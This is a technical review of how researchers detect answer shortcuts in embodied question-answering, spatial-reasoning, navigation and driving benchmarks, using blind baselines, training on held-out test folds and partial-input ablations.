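1. They recorded people talking while they played cooperative games, and selected or adapted questions whose answers depend on the surroundings. One asks whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest.
2. For each question, they found two environments with different answers, partly by searching the game's files and partly by hand.
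3. They offered the same two answers as options in both environments.
4. Reviewers walked through the environments and answered the questions. Shelton and colleagues then removed any question that turned out to have the same answer in both.

This left 424 items, or 212 questions that each appear twice.

As with the paired photographs, a deterministic blind model can be right at most once per pair. If it answers question $q$ with $f(q)$, and the correct answers in the two environments are $y$ and $y'$, then

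$$\mathbf{1}[f(q)=y] + \mathbf{1}[f(q)=y'] \le 1$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over $n$ questions gives at most $n$ correct answers to $2n$ items, or 50%. Even a blind model that had memorised the whole answer key could do no better, because its input doesn't identify the environment. If the model answers at random, its expected accuracy on a pair is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(y \mid q)+P(y' \mid q)\big)$, which is also at most 50%, though it can score higher by chance in a single run.

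Blind GPT-4o answered 215 of the 424 items correctly (50.7%). A blind model that always chose the same option for the same question could get at most 212, so GPT-4o must have chosen different options for the same question at least three times. It scored 82.7% when given screenshots from people who had walked around to find the answer.

Shelton and colleagues contrast this 32-point gap with the 6.3-point gap in OpenEQA's active setting. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenEQA's agents had to collect their own images, while GPT-4o received images from a person who already knew what to look for. The 16-point gap in OpenEQA's episodic-memory setting is a fairer comparison, although the models and answer formats still differ.

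The balancing rules out answering without any visual input, but a model could still use an irrelevant visual cue that happens to distinguish the two environments. The 82.7% also does not show that a model can explore. People needed to move in all but three of the recordings, so an agent without their screenshots would have to search for itself.

### How newer benchmarks check themselves

Blind baselines are now fairly common. *SAW-Bench* (2026), for example, includes a model that gets only the text. In *ESI-BENCH*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) present 3,081 tasks in which an agent can move, look around and handle objects for up to 30 steps before it answers. GPT-4o proposed the objects, their positions and the questions, and Hong and colleagues worried that patterns in its proposals might give away answers. They went further than a blind baseline by having three human reviewers check each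 task and reject those that a model could solve from the first view or from general expectations.

Hong and colleagues then measured the shortcuts that remained, using two baselines. One gets only the question, and the other also gets an unordered list of the relevant object types. Neither gets images, positions or a history of actions. The table compares both baselines with Gemini 3.1, which was tested with a single fixed view and with active exploration.

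| Task category | Question only | Question and object types | Single view | Active exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 36.6% | 39.3% | 42.5% | 56.9% |
| Perceptual Grounding | 26.1% | 28.3% | 32.8% | 66.3% |
| Specular Reflection | 47.2% | 49.5% | 47.2% | 50.4% |
| Enumerative Perception | 24.3% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 22.6% |

Exploring the scene raises scores by an average of 20 points over answering from the question alone. The gain is much larger in Perceptual Grounding, where an object may be behind a wall or look like something else from one side. In Specular Reflection, which involves mirrors, exploring adds only three points.

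In Hong and colleagues' results, the blind model does better than the exploring one on Enumerative Perception, which tests counting. This contradicts their statement that exploration still substantially outperforms the shortcut baselines there. Many of these scenes have objects hidden under blankets or inside other objects, so a model that counts only what it sees will often count too few, and a blind guess at a typical number can be closer.

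They also report an average normalised answer entropy of 0.92, but this measures balance within a category of tasks, not within each question. It would not show the problem with the dogs and cats, so the blind scores are better evidence.

A further check compared the tasks GPT-4o wrote with a matched set written by people. All four AI systems and the human participants scored higher on the machine-written tasks, by 2.7 to 4.4 points. GPT-5, for example, scored 51.6% on the machine-written tasks and 48.9% on the human-written ones. Humans scored 3.2 points higher on the machine-written tasks, so these are probably just slightly easier and don't contain clues that only a language model could use. But every participant could explore the scene, so running the blind baselines on both sets would have tested more directly for clues in the wording.

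Yang and Fernando (2026), in *ERQA-Plus*, try to prevent shortcuts while writing the questions. Their rules require wording that doesn't reveal visual clues and wrong options that are plausible, and an AI judge scores the resulting questions. Their main results include no blind model. On a sample of 300 questions, the better of two AI judges correlated only 0.42 with human ratings, so its approval is weak evidence that the questions are free of shortcuts.

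An agent can also beat chance on questions about a scene it has barely explored. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to find an object in a simulated house and then answer questions about things along a reference route. The agent, a four-billion-parameter model, reached none of its 200 targets and travelled about one metre on average. It still answered 45.5% of 800 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 33.0% expected from random guessing. The same model scored 45.4% without images and 57.4% with images from the reference route.

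The exploring agent and the blind model nearly tied partly by coincidence, because they did better on different kinds of questions. The blind model scored 65.0% on questions about which room something was in, compared with 46.3% for the agent, but its prompt included the name of the target room. On questions about whether an object had gone out of view, the agent scored 61.8% and the blind model 36.3%. The test also stopped an agent after eight steps without a change of position, even if it was turning to look around, and this rule ended 172 of the 200 episodes.

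Even the images from the reference route contained a shortcut. For questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, Garg and colleagues gave the model a selection of these images, and the number of images equalled the correct answer in 69 of 116 cases. Answering with the number of images, regardless of their content, would score 59.5%, while the model scored about 68%. A blind baseline can't reveal this shortcut because it receives no images.

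### When a good guess is a skill

A household robot should know that refrigerators are usually in kitchens, and it would be odd to penalise it for that. Das and colleagues list this kind of common sense among the abilities their task requires. For example, an agent looking for a car should think of the garage. They intended this knowledge to guide the agent's search, but a blind model uses it to answer without searching.

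Skipping it can be reasonable. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of looking. If looking settles the question, the robot should look whenever

$$(1-p)L > c$$

If someone asks which room the refrigerator is in, guessing is fine because the guess is probably right and a mistake does little harm. If someone asks whether the stove is off, it makes sense to check even when a guess is 99% likely to be right. Shelton and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that has to say what is behind a concrete slab. An answer based on what is usually behind concrete slabs would not help the rescuers.

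Ordinary accuracy ignores these differences, since it weighs every error equally and doesn't penalize looking. A score that rewards efficiency can be worse. OpenEQA also multiplies each answer's score by $l/\max(p,l)$, where $p$ is now the length of the agent's path and $l$ that of a reference path. An agent that answers without moving has $p=0$, so its score isn't reduced. Majumdar and colleagues give no efficiency score for blind models, but by this formula blind GPT-4 would get 35.5%, while GPT-4V got 7.5%.

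Where the knowledge comes from also matters. GPT-4's guesses on OpenEQA draw on general knowledge, some of which would be useful in a real home. The blind models for EQA v1 learned from that dataset's own training questions, so they also picked up its designers' taste in colours, which may be useless elsewhere. The Test-set Stress-Test trains a text-only model on the test questions themselves to find such dataset-specific patterns.

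Guessing is a skill only if the robot knows when its guess is unreliable. The trajectories in ESI-Bench suggest that current models are weak at this. Humans found a view that could distinguish between competing answers in 62.7% of their attempts, compared with 31.5% for Gemini 3.1 and 28.7% for GPT-5. Humans also changed their answer after seeing more in 41.3% of attempts, while the models did so in less than 20%. Hong and colleagues describe models that settle on an answer early and stay confident no matter how weak their evidence is.

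Per-question balancing exposes a model that guesses the usual answer without seeing the scene, but it also makes unusual answers as common as usual ones, so the score is a poor estimate of how often a robot would be right in an ordinary home. A benchmark could instead keep the natural mix of homes and report results separately for those where the usual answer is wrong. Garg and colleagues suggest creating such cases by putting objects in atypical rooms. If the refrigerator is in the garage, a robot that uses its expectations to guide a search would look in the kitchen first and then find the refrigerator, while one that only guesses would answer "kitchen".

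## Training a text-only model on the test questions to find predictable answers

Blind baselines like those for embodied question answering show what a model can guess from what it already knows, so they can miss patterns that the model would quickly learn from examples. On the VSI-Bench benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.1% on counting questions without seeing the scene, although always answering "2" would have scored 62.1%.

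In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose finding such patterns by training a text-only model on part of a test set and measuring how well it answers the remaining questions. They developed this method, the Test-set Stress-Test, mainly on VSI-Bench.

### What VSI-Bench asks

In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made VSI-Bench from 288 videos of real indoor scenes, including homes, offices and factories. A model watches a recorded tour and answers questions about it, without moving through the scene. The videos come with 3D scans and object labels, so a program could insert object names into question templates and compute most of the answers.

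The test has 5,130 questions in eight tasks. Four tasks require a numerical answer: the number of objects of a given kind, the length of an object, the distance between two objects, or the size of the room. The other four are multiple choice and cover which object is closest to another, in which direction something lies for a person standing at one object and facing another, which turns are missing from a route, and in what order objects first appear.

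A numerical answer $\hat y$ can earn partial credit if it is close to the correct value $y$:

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.5,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right]$$

The answer scores 0.1 for each of ten error limits that it stays under, from 50% down to 5%. If there are three chairs, answering "2" is a 33% error, which is below four of the limits, so it scores 0.4.

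When Yang and colleagues withheld the video, six of the strongest models generally scored lower than they would have by always giving each task's most common answer. The researchers took this as evidence that the video is essential. But a model that has never seen the benchmark's answers doesn't know which ones are common. One model, LongVILA-8B, happened to favour "2" and scored 47.4% on counting without the video.

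The answer "2" is so common partly because Yang and colleagues left out objects that occur only once. *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilds the benchmark, reports that "2" is correct for 53% of the counting questions. The rest of the 62.1% score comes from partial credit for rooms with three of an object.

This is a statistical shortcut because it relies on a regularity in the test set. A knowledge-based shortcut relies instead on facts about the world, such as the typical height of a refrigerator. A blind test of a model that was not trained on the test questions mainly detects knowledge-based shortcuts.

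### The Test-set Stress-Test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the test questions at random into $k$ parts, called folds. Brown and colleagues use five.
2. Train a language model on $k-1$ of the folds. It gets the questions, answer options and correct answers, but no images or video.
3. Have the model answer the questions in the remaining fold.
4. Repeat this for every fold, starting from the untrained model each time.

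Every question then has an answer from a model that did not train on it. If $D_j$ is fold $j$, $f_{-j}$ the model trained without it, $m$ the benchmark's scoring rule and $N$ the number of questions, the benchmark-level score is

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_j} m\big(f_{-j}(x),\,y\big)$$

The gain is $T - T_0$, where $T_0$ is the model's zero-shot score on the same text. Each question $x$ also gets a bias score $s(x)$, which is high when the model can answer $x$ from its text after training on the other folds.

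Scoring only held-out questions matters because a model can otherwise benefit from the answers it is tested on. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) describes a simpler experiment that put VSI-Bench's average object and room sizes in the prompt of a model that could also see the video. The model's score rose from 47% to 64% on object size and from 24% to 38% on room size. However, each average included the answer to the question being asked, so for a rare object the average could be close to that answer.

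This invented example has six counting questions, two folds and a learner that always gives the most common answer in its training fold. An answer is correct only if the number is exactly right.

| Fold | Question | Correct answer | Guess before training | Guess after training on the other fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many chairs? | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | How many tables? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | How many pillows? | 4 | 2 | 2 |
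| 2 | How many lamps? | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | How many doors? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | How many windows? | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The untrained guesses are reasonable for an ordinary room, but all six are wrong, so we would find no predictable answers with a blind test that skipped training. After training, the learner gets four of six right, a gain of 67 percentage points, and $s(x)$ is 1 for the chairs, tables, lamps and doors and 0 for the pillows and windows.

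### Predicting sizes from object names

A language model learns patterns that nobody specified in advance, but it doesn't show which ones it learned. Brown and colleagues therefore also use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It needs hand-defined inputs, such as the object's name and the average answer for that object in the training folds, but it runs without a graphics processor and shows which inputs were most useful.

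On the object-size questions, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. The average log size of objects with the same name had an importance of 0.968 out of 1 as an input. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 centimetres in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so guessing the average is typically off by about 4%, which is within even the strictest error limit. Ceiling lights average 71.8 centimetres with a standard deviation of 55.8, so guessing the average often scores zero.

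The two kinds of shortcut overlap here, because a model can guess a dishwasher's size from general knowledge about dishwashers or from the average size in the test set. GPT-4o scored 36.7% on object size without visual input or any training on VSI-Bench.

Hand-made input features can also leak answers. For CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images, Brown and colleagues list a feature that records how often a held-out question's correct answer occurs in the training folds. Computing it requires knowing that answer, so they exclude it from the reported scores.

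### Why similar blind scores can hide different problems

Training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which also uses templates. (The first version of the paper reported gains of 31.4 and 33.3 points with a different language model, but the October 2026 revision replaced those figures.) The model learned little on MMMU, which consists of college-level exam questions with images. Yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image.

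Suppose a blind model scores 40% on each of two benchmarks. The first has exam questions, some of which the model can answer from what it already knows. Training it on a question about chemistry won't help it with one about art history, so its score stays near 40%. The second has template questions whose answers are unevenly distributed. A few hundred examples are enough for the model to learn which answers are common, so its score rises. The Stress-Test therefore distinguishes two benchmarks that look the same in the blind test.

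The first benchmark needs questions whose text doesn't contain enough information to answer them, while rebalancing the answers would help with the second.

Part of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer. GPT-4o's blind score for room size was exactly 0%, which suggests that it refused to estimate or gave unusable answers. Training teaches a model to always give a plausible number, which would raise its score even if the answers were not unusually predictable.

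Models shouldn't be trained on the test set, so the gain from doing so matters only if ordinary training data contain the same patterns, as they do for VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Train-10k, a training set in the style of the benchmark. Its score rose 20.4 points with video, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and 18.8 points without video, from 25.9% to 44.7%. Most of the improvement with video was therefore possible without seeing the video, though this doesn't prove that the model used the same patterns when it could see.

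*ReVSI* gives more direct evidence of how fine-tuned models behave. It removes every frame that shows the object in a counting question, so the correct answer becomes zero. People answered zero in 100% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 55.8%, and VST-7B, a version of that model fine-tuned for spatial questions, in 1.1%. Many fine-tuned models train on data generated like VSI-Bench, where zero is probably never the answer, so they may have learned never to give it. That would be a statistical shortcut, but it wouldn't show that the models ignore the video when the objects are present.

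### Iterative Bias Pruning

One way to repair a benchmark is to delete its most predictable questions. Brown and colleagues' Iterative Bias Pruning does this in small batches:

1. Compute $s(x)$ for every remaining question.
2. Stop if no score exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, remove a batch of questions with the highest scores.
4. Return to the first step, unless the total number removed has reached a preset limit.

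The repeated scoring matters because each removal changes which answers are common. In the invented example, removing the questions about chairs and lamps leaves the answers 2 and 4 in one fold and 2 and 3 in the other. The learner must now break a tie at random, and its expected score falls from 67% to 25%. Removing all four questions with a score of 1 at once would leave only the answers 4 and 3. The learner would then score zero in a two-fold test, but the test wouldn't detect the new bias created by pruning, which is that "2" never occurs. Anyone who noticed this could use it to guess better.

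Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, which leaves out 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). They chose which questions to remove using hand-written filters for each question type, and treat the result as a pilot for the automated procedure. On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score falls from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, so the gap widens from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

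The table compares this with automated pruning.

| How questions were removed | Share removed | Gap between sighted and blind scores |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 12.4 |
| Automated, ranking all numerical and all multiple-choice questions separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Automated, with the same share from each question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Automated, with as many from each type as the hand-written filters removed | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
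| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| At random, at the same rates | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |

The filters greatly changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, where a blind model has a 50% chance of guessing right. The easy questions therefore make up 9% of the debiased version, up from 4%. But removing the same number of questions of each type at random left the gap at 12.4 points, so the new mix alone doesn't explain the wider gap.

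Pruning seems to have little effect on benchmarks where the Stress-Test finds few predictable answers. On MMMU, removing the 100 highest-ranked of 900 questions changed the gap for another model from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing questions at random gave an average gap of 6.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the change could easily be due to chance.

The debiased version also affects models unevenly. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, another model trained on spatial questions, but changed by between −0.5 and 2.2 points for the five models with neither such specialised training nor fine-tuning by Brown and colleagues. This would be expected if the filters removed patterns that models learn from specialised training.

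A good score on the debiased version does not prove spatial understanding. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its smaller model scores 62.7% on VSI-Bench and 56.4% on the debiased version, and presents the second score as evidence of robust spatial cognition. Supporting that conclusion would require testing the same model without video, since the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B still scores 32.0% on the debiased version when tested this way.

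*ReVSI* takes the more laborious approach of writing new questions, based on fresh annotations of 381 scenes. It brings back some objects that occur only once and adds questions about the combined number of two kinds of object. Always giving the most common answer now scores 52.2% on counting instead of 62.1%, and 17.4% on object size instead of 29.9%. On distances between objects, however, its score rose from 32.0% to 40.1%, so rewriting questions, like pruning them, can make some answers more predictable.

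### Questions about the same room

VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per scene, and a random split spreads questions about the same room across several folds. The text never names the room, but an unusual object can identify it. Yang and colleagues show a scene with a suitcase. One question asks how far the suitcase is from the kettle, and another asks where the microwave is for someone standing by the sofa and facing the suitcase. A model trained on some of the questions about this room may have learned something about its layout that helps with the others.

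If questions about the same room are split across folds, a text-only model can learn facts about the room from some questions and use them to answer others. Those facts would be useless in a new building, so the score overstates what a model could learn from training data about other rooms. Designers can avoid this by keeping all questions about a room in the same fold.

### What a low score leaves open

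The Stress-Test gives only a lower bound on how predictable the answers are from text, because a stronger model, more training or better inputs might produce a gain where it shows none. The choice of model also affects which questions look biased. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only 59.7% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. The language model and the random forest agreed even less. Of the 1,132 questions that at least one of them removed, both removed only 68. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

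Because the test uses only text, it also can't detect shortcuts in the images. It doesn't show how much a particular model relies on the patterns it finds, because it measures the benchmark. *GeoLatent* (2026) compares two versions of a model that score almost the same on the spatial benchmark ViewSpatial, 43.2% and 42.4%. Replacing the images with blank ones removed 88% of the first version's advantage over chance, but only 60% of the second's. On questions about a person's viewpoint, the second version did better with blank images (44.7%) than with real ones (31.9%).

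## Navigation and driving with one input removed

Researchers use partial-input tests to check whether an agent can find its way through a house without seeing it, much as a text-only model can guess the answer to a question. They replace one input with zeros, retrain the same architecture, and compare the result with the full agent and with simple baselines, such as random actions or the most common answer. If the agent without vision beats the random one, it has learned some regularity in the routes or instructions.

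Researchers can also blank the camera of a trained agent. This measures how much that agent depends on its camera, but the agent may do badly simply because it has never seen a blank image. Retraining the agent with the camera blanked avoids this problem and shows how well an agent can do on the benchmark without images.

### Finding the way without vision or language

In *Shifting the Baseline* (2018), Thomason, Gordon and Bisk retrained agents on three datasets. In Room-to-Room, an agent follows written directions through scans of real homes. In IQUAD V1 and EQA, an agent answers questions about simulated rooms and houses, and Thomason and colleagues tested navigation and question answering separately on both. For IQUAD V1, they made a navigation task called THOR-Nav, in which the agent must approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave.

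At each step, the agent $\mathcal M$ chooses an action

$$a_t = \mathcal M(V_t, L, a_{t-1}; W)$$

from the current image $V_t$, the instruction or question $L$, its previous action $a_{t-1}$ and a list $W$ of the actions that are possible, which shows when a wall blocks the way. Thomason and colleagues set $V_t$, $L$ or both to zero and left the rest of the architecture unchanged. The table gives the results in held-out environments.

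| Agent | Room-to-Room, success | THOR-Nav, success | EQA, final distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 19.6% | 18.1% | 4.17 m |
| Simple baseline | 16.3% | 1.5% | 4.21 m |
| Previous action only | 17.1% | 2.9% | 4.53 m |
| Vision without language | 16.6% | 7.5% | 4.11 m |
| Language without vision | 22.1% | 3.5% | 4.64 m |

The Room-to-Room baseline picks a random direction and takes up to five steps forward, the THOR-Nav baseline takes 100 random actions, and the EQA baseline is a simpler trained agent with all the inputs. On every task, an agent without vision or without language beat the baseline. On Room-to-Room and EQA, one of these agents also beat the full agent by a small margin.

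In familiar THOR-Nav rooms, the agent without language succeeded 35.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for random actions. The task has only three possible targets, so if they are equally common, an agent that always walks to the fridge could succeed about a third of the time.

The paths contain regularities too. In the Room-to-Room training data, an agent hardly ever turns left immediately after turning right, and it can do fairly well by moving forward an average number of steps. An agent that gets only its previous action and the list of possible actions can use these regularities to beat the baseline. In EQA episodes that start ten actions from the target, that agent stopped an average of 0.89 metres from the target, compared with 0.97 metres for the full agent.

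The largest gain that Thomason and colleagues highlight is on EQA question answering, where a language-only model beat the most common answer by 29 percentage points. It got 48.8% right and a vision-only model 44.2%, compared with 19.8% for always giving the most common answer and 64.0% for the full model. This agrees with the blindfold study of the same dataset. But on IQUAD V1, neither single-input model beat the 41.7% baseline by more than two points, while the full model scored above 88%. IQUAD V1 randomises the arrangement of objects so that neither the question nor the scene alone reveals the answer.

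The Room-to-Room result also depends on the training procedure. The agents in the table learned by teacher forcing, which moves the agent along the correct route whatever it predicts, so it never experiences the consequences of a mistake. With student forcing, the agent follows its own predictions and learns which action would put it back on the shortest path. The full agent then succeeded in 21.8% of episodes in unfamiliar homes, compared with 13.9% without vision and 13.3% without language, so an agent can learn to benefit from both inputs on this benchmark. But a blind agent had the highest score in unfamiliar homes under either procedure, 22.1%, so the score alone doesn't show whether an agent has learned to use vision.

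Thomason and colleagues recommended that new papers remove vision and language separately, since many had removed only one. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) adds finer controls to test whether a controller given camera images uses them to steer. It compares the controller's response to the true image with its responses to a grey image, random noise, another image from the same scenario and an image from a different scenario. It also submits the true image twice, because two responses to the same image can differ by chance.

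### Predicting a recorded drive

Driving planners face a similar problem, because the car's own motion predicts much of its future path. nuScenes is a dataset of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A planner gets the sensor data from one moment and predicts the car's positions over the next three seconds. Researchers then measure the L2 error, the distance in metres between the predicted positions and the human driver's actual ones, and how often the predicted path collides with something. In this open-loop scoring, the planner never controls the car, so each prediction starts from the human driver's position and mistakes don't accumulate.

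Suppose a planner just assumes that the car keeps its current velocity. If $p_t$ is the car's true position after $t$ seconds, $\hat p_t$ the predicted one and $a$ the largest acceleration in that time, then

$$\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

If a car's acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s², extrapolating its position at constant velocity is off by no more than 10 centimetres after one second and 90 centimetres after three. Extrapolation is thus nearly right in steady traffic. The car's motion also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has started to brake for a red light, a model can predict the stop from the deceleration without detecting the light.

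Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network, AD-MLP, on 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, about 20% less than the 0.37 metres of VAD, the best camera-based planner they compared it with. Past positions and headings alone gave an error of 0.97 metres, and adding acceleration, velocity and the command brought it down to 0.49, 0.35 and 0.29. The command itself comes from the recording, since it is "turn left" if the car moves more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. (VAD gets the command as well.)

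VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but the difference amounts to two or three of 4,819 samples. The collision check also divided the road into half-metre squares, a grid so coarse that it produced false collisions for about 2% of the human driver's trajectories.

### How much a planner relies on the car's own motion

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past positions come from a human driver, not the planner. They removed these positions and kept the command and the ego status, which is the car's current velocity, acceleration and yaw angle. The error was still only 0.35 metres. Even a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than two well-known camera-based planners without access to the ego status, VAD (1.25) and UniAD (1.03).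 Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this largely to the data, 73.9% of which consist of driving straight.

Li and colleagues then altered the inputs of a trained VAD model that used ego status. Blank camera images reduced its object detection and map scores to zero but raised its planning error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed input, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The cameras had some effect, since blank images raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%.

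A planner with better perception can even score worse when results are averaged over mostly straight driving. When Li and colleagues also trained their own camera-based planner to recognise the road map, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. But turns make up only 13% of the evaluation data. The planner's overall error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, and its overall collision rate also rose.

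Li and colleagues also proposed the Curb Collision Rate, which measures how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. The camera-based planners do better on this metric, with UniAD scoring 1.59% and VAD 2.47%, compared with 2.93% for the network without cameras and 8.62% for going straight. But a planner can also score well by barely moving. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its Curb Collision Rate improved to 1.23% although its average error was over six metres.

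### Following target points in CARLA

In closed-loop scoring, the planner drives the car and the simulator computes what the car's cameras see next, so mistakes can build up. CARLA is the most widely used simulator for this. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction.

By 2023 the leading models that learned to drive by imitating recorded drives completed most of their routes without any special training in how to recover from errors. Such models should have trouble recovering, because a small steering error takes them to a position that the recordings don't cover, where they are likely to make a larger one. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found that the models were relying on target points, which are map positions that describe the route, about 30 metres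 apart on average and always in the centre of a lane.

Jaeger and colleagues trained one of these models, TransFuser, in two versions, one given target points and the other given only commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of the route on average and never strayed far from it. The version with only commands completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

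Then they forced the car out of its lane. The model planned a path to the nearest target point, even though the situation was unlike anything in training. When the point is close, this brings the car back to the centre of the lane and erases the accumulated error. When the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and drives into the opposite lane. In one such case, TransFuser predicted quite accurately where the road ran, but its planned path didn't follow the road.

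Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the network lost this information when it averaged its features over the whole scene, which discards their positions. They replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which preserves them. This reduced collisions with fixed objects, which are found only outside the lanes, from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Training on shifted and rotated camera views reduced them to 0.10, and the two changes together raised the driving score from 39 to 49.

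Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found in *LEAD* that the improved model still steered aggressively toward a target point in an adjacent lane, regardless of the traffic. They give two reasons. A single point doesn't specify a manoeuvre such as a lane change, so heading straight for it is a convenient rule, and the network received the point so late that it could hardly combine it with the sensor data. Feeding in the point earlier raised the driving score on the Longest6 v2 benchmark from 34 to 41, and then supplying three points instead of one raised it to 42. But the car now left its route more often, because it no longer made up for weak lane-keeping by steering back to the target points.

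### What newer driving benchmarks changed

One response was to keep using recorded drives but change the scoring. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates the planned path for four seconds while the other traffic moves as recorded, and scores safety, progress and comfort instead of similarity to the human driver. It also excludes scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed. A network given only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100 on this benchmark, while the best camera-based planners score about 94, so the shortcut seemed to be gone.

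*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tests a stronger substitute for cameras by giving a planner called DrivoR stored image features from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features show the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the current traffic. The table compares this version of the planner with versions that had cameras or only ego status. Scores are comparable only within a row.

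| Benchmark | Cameras | Ego status only | Ego status and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, safety tests | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |

On NAVSIM, the planner with memories performs nearly as well as the one with cameras. The planner with memories drives more cautiously, and over four seconds the initial ego status often shows that the human driver is already braking. Testing in a held-out city would not solve this, since a planner can detect the layout of an unfamiliar road and still ignore the traffic on it.

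HUGSIM, RealEngine's closed-loop tests and Bench2Drive all let the planner's actions affect what happens next, but the camera's advantage on HUGSIM is small. Löwens and colleagues suggest this is because its scenarios come from just 12 mostly straight routes. Memories did worst in RealEngine's safety tests, which insert road users absent from the original recording. So it matters what the planner has to react to, as well as whether scoring is closed-loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) also supports this. Its driving is more varied, and AD-MLP had the worst open-loop error of the planners tested as well as the worst closed-loop score.

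Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, has 220 short routes, each with one difficult traffic situation. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) lists a driving score of 18.05 and a success rate of zero there for AD-MLP, a blind baseline. Stronger blind baselines are possible. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) programmed a car to drive toward the target points at a constant five metres per second without using any sensors. On a subset of ten routes, it scored 48.57, compared with 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD.

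UniAD's score also depended partly on the benchmark's default controller, which converts a planned path into steering but under certain conditions steers toward the target point instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this behavior, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and it completed none of the routes successfully, while VAD's score barely changed. Of the eight models they examined, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller. The best of the others score around 95 on the full benchmark, which simple target-point following is unlikely to explain.

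Zimmerlin and colleagues show another weakness in CARLA's driving score, which a car can sometimes improve by stopping early. If infractions come at a steady rate, the score after a fraction $r$ of the route is roughly $r e^{-\lambda r}$, where $\lambda$ reflects how often they occur and how heavily they count. The score is highest at $r = 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 3$, a car that stops a third of the way along scores about 12 out of 100, compared with about 5 for one that finishes.

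### Shortcuts that use every input

A benchmark is a weak test of vision if a blind model, one given no visual input, scores high on it. A low blind score is little evidence that the benchmark does test vision because, as with the Stress-Test, a better blind model might score higher. The constant-speed car on Bench2Drive showed how much a blind score can depend on the choice of baseline.

A model that beats every blind agent may still use its inputs badly. Replacing TransFuser's target points with commands made it much worse at following its route, but one would expect the same of a model that used target points properly. That test therefore did not reveal the shortcut, which became visible only when the car was forced out of its lane.

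In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) describe a similar case in a planner that gets a list of nearby objects instead of camera images and scores 92.4 on Bench2Drive. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, the planner still planned to swerve. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign in the car's path, it planned to drive on. The planner also used the car's rotation as a cue that overtaking was safe. When they turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, it planned to accelerate into oncoming traffic. In the demonstrations, the car turned out to overtake only when the road was free. A planner with no information about objects would presumably do badly on these routes, so a partial-input test would not reveal either problem.

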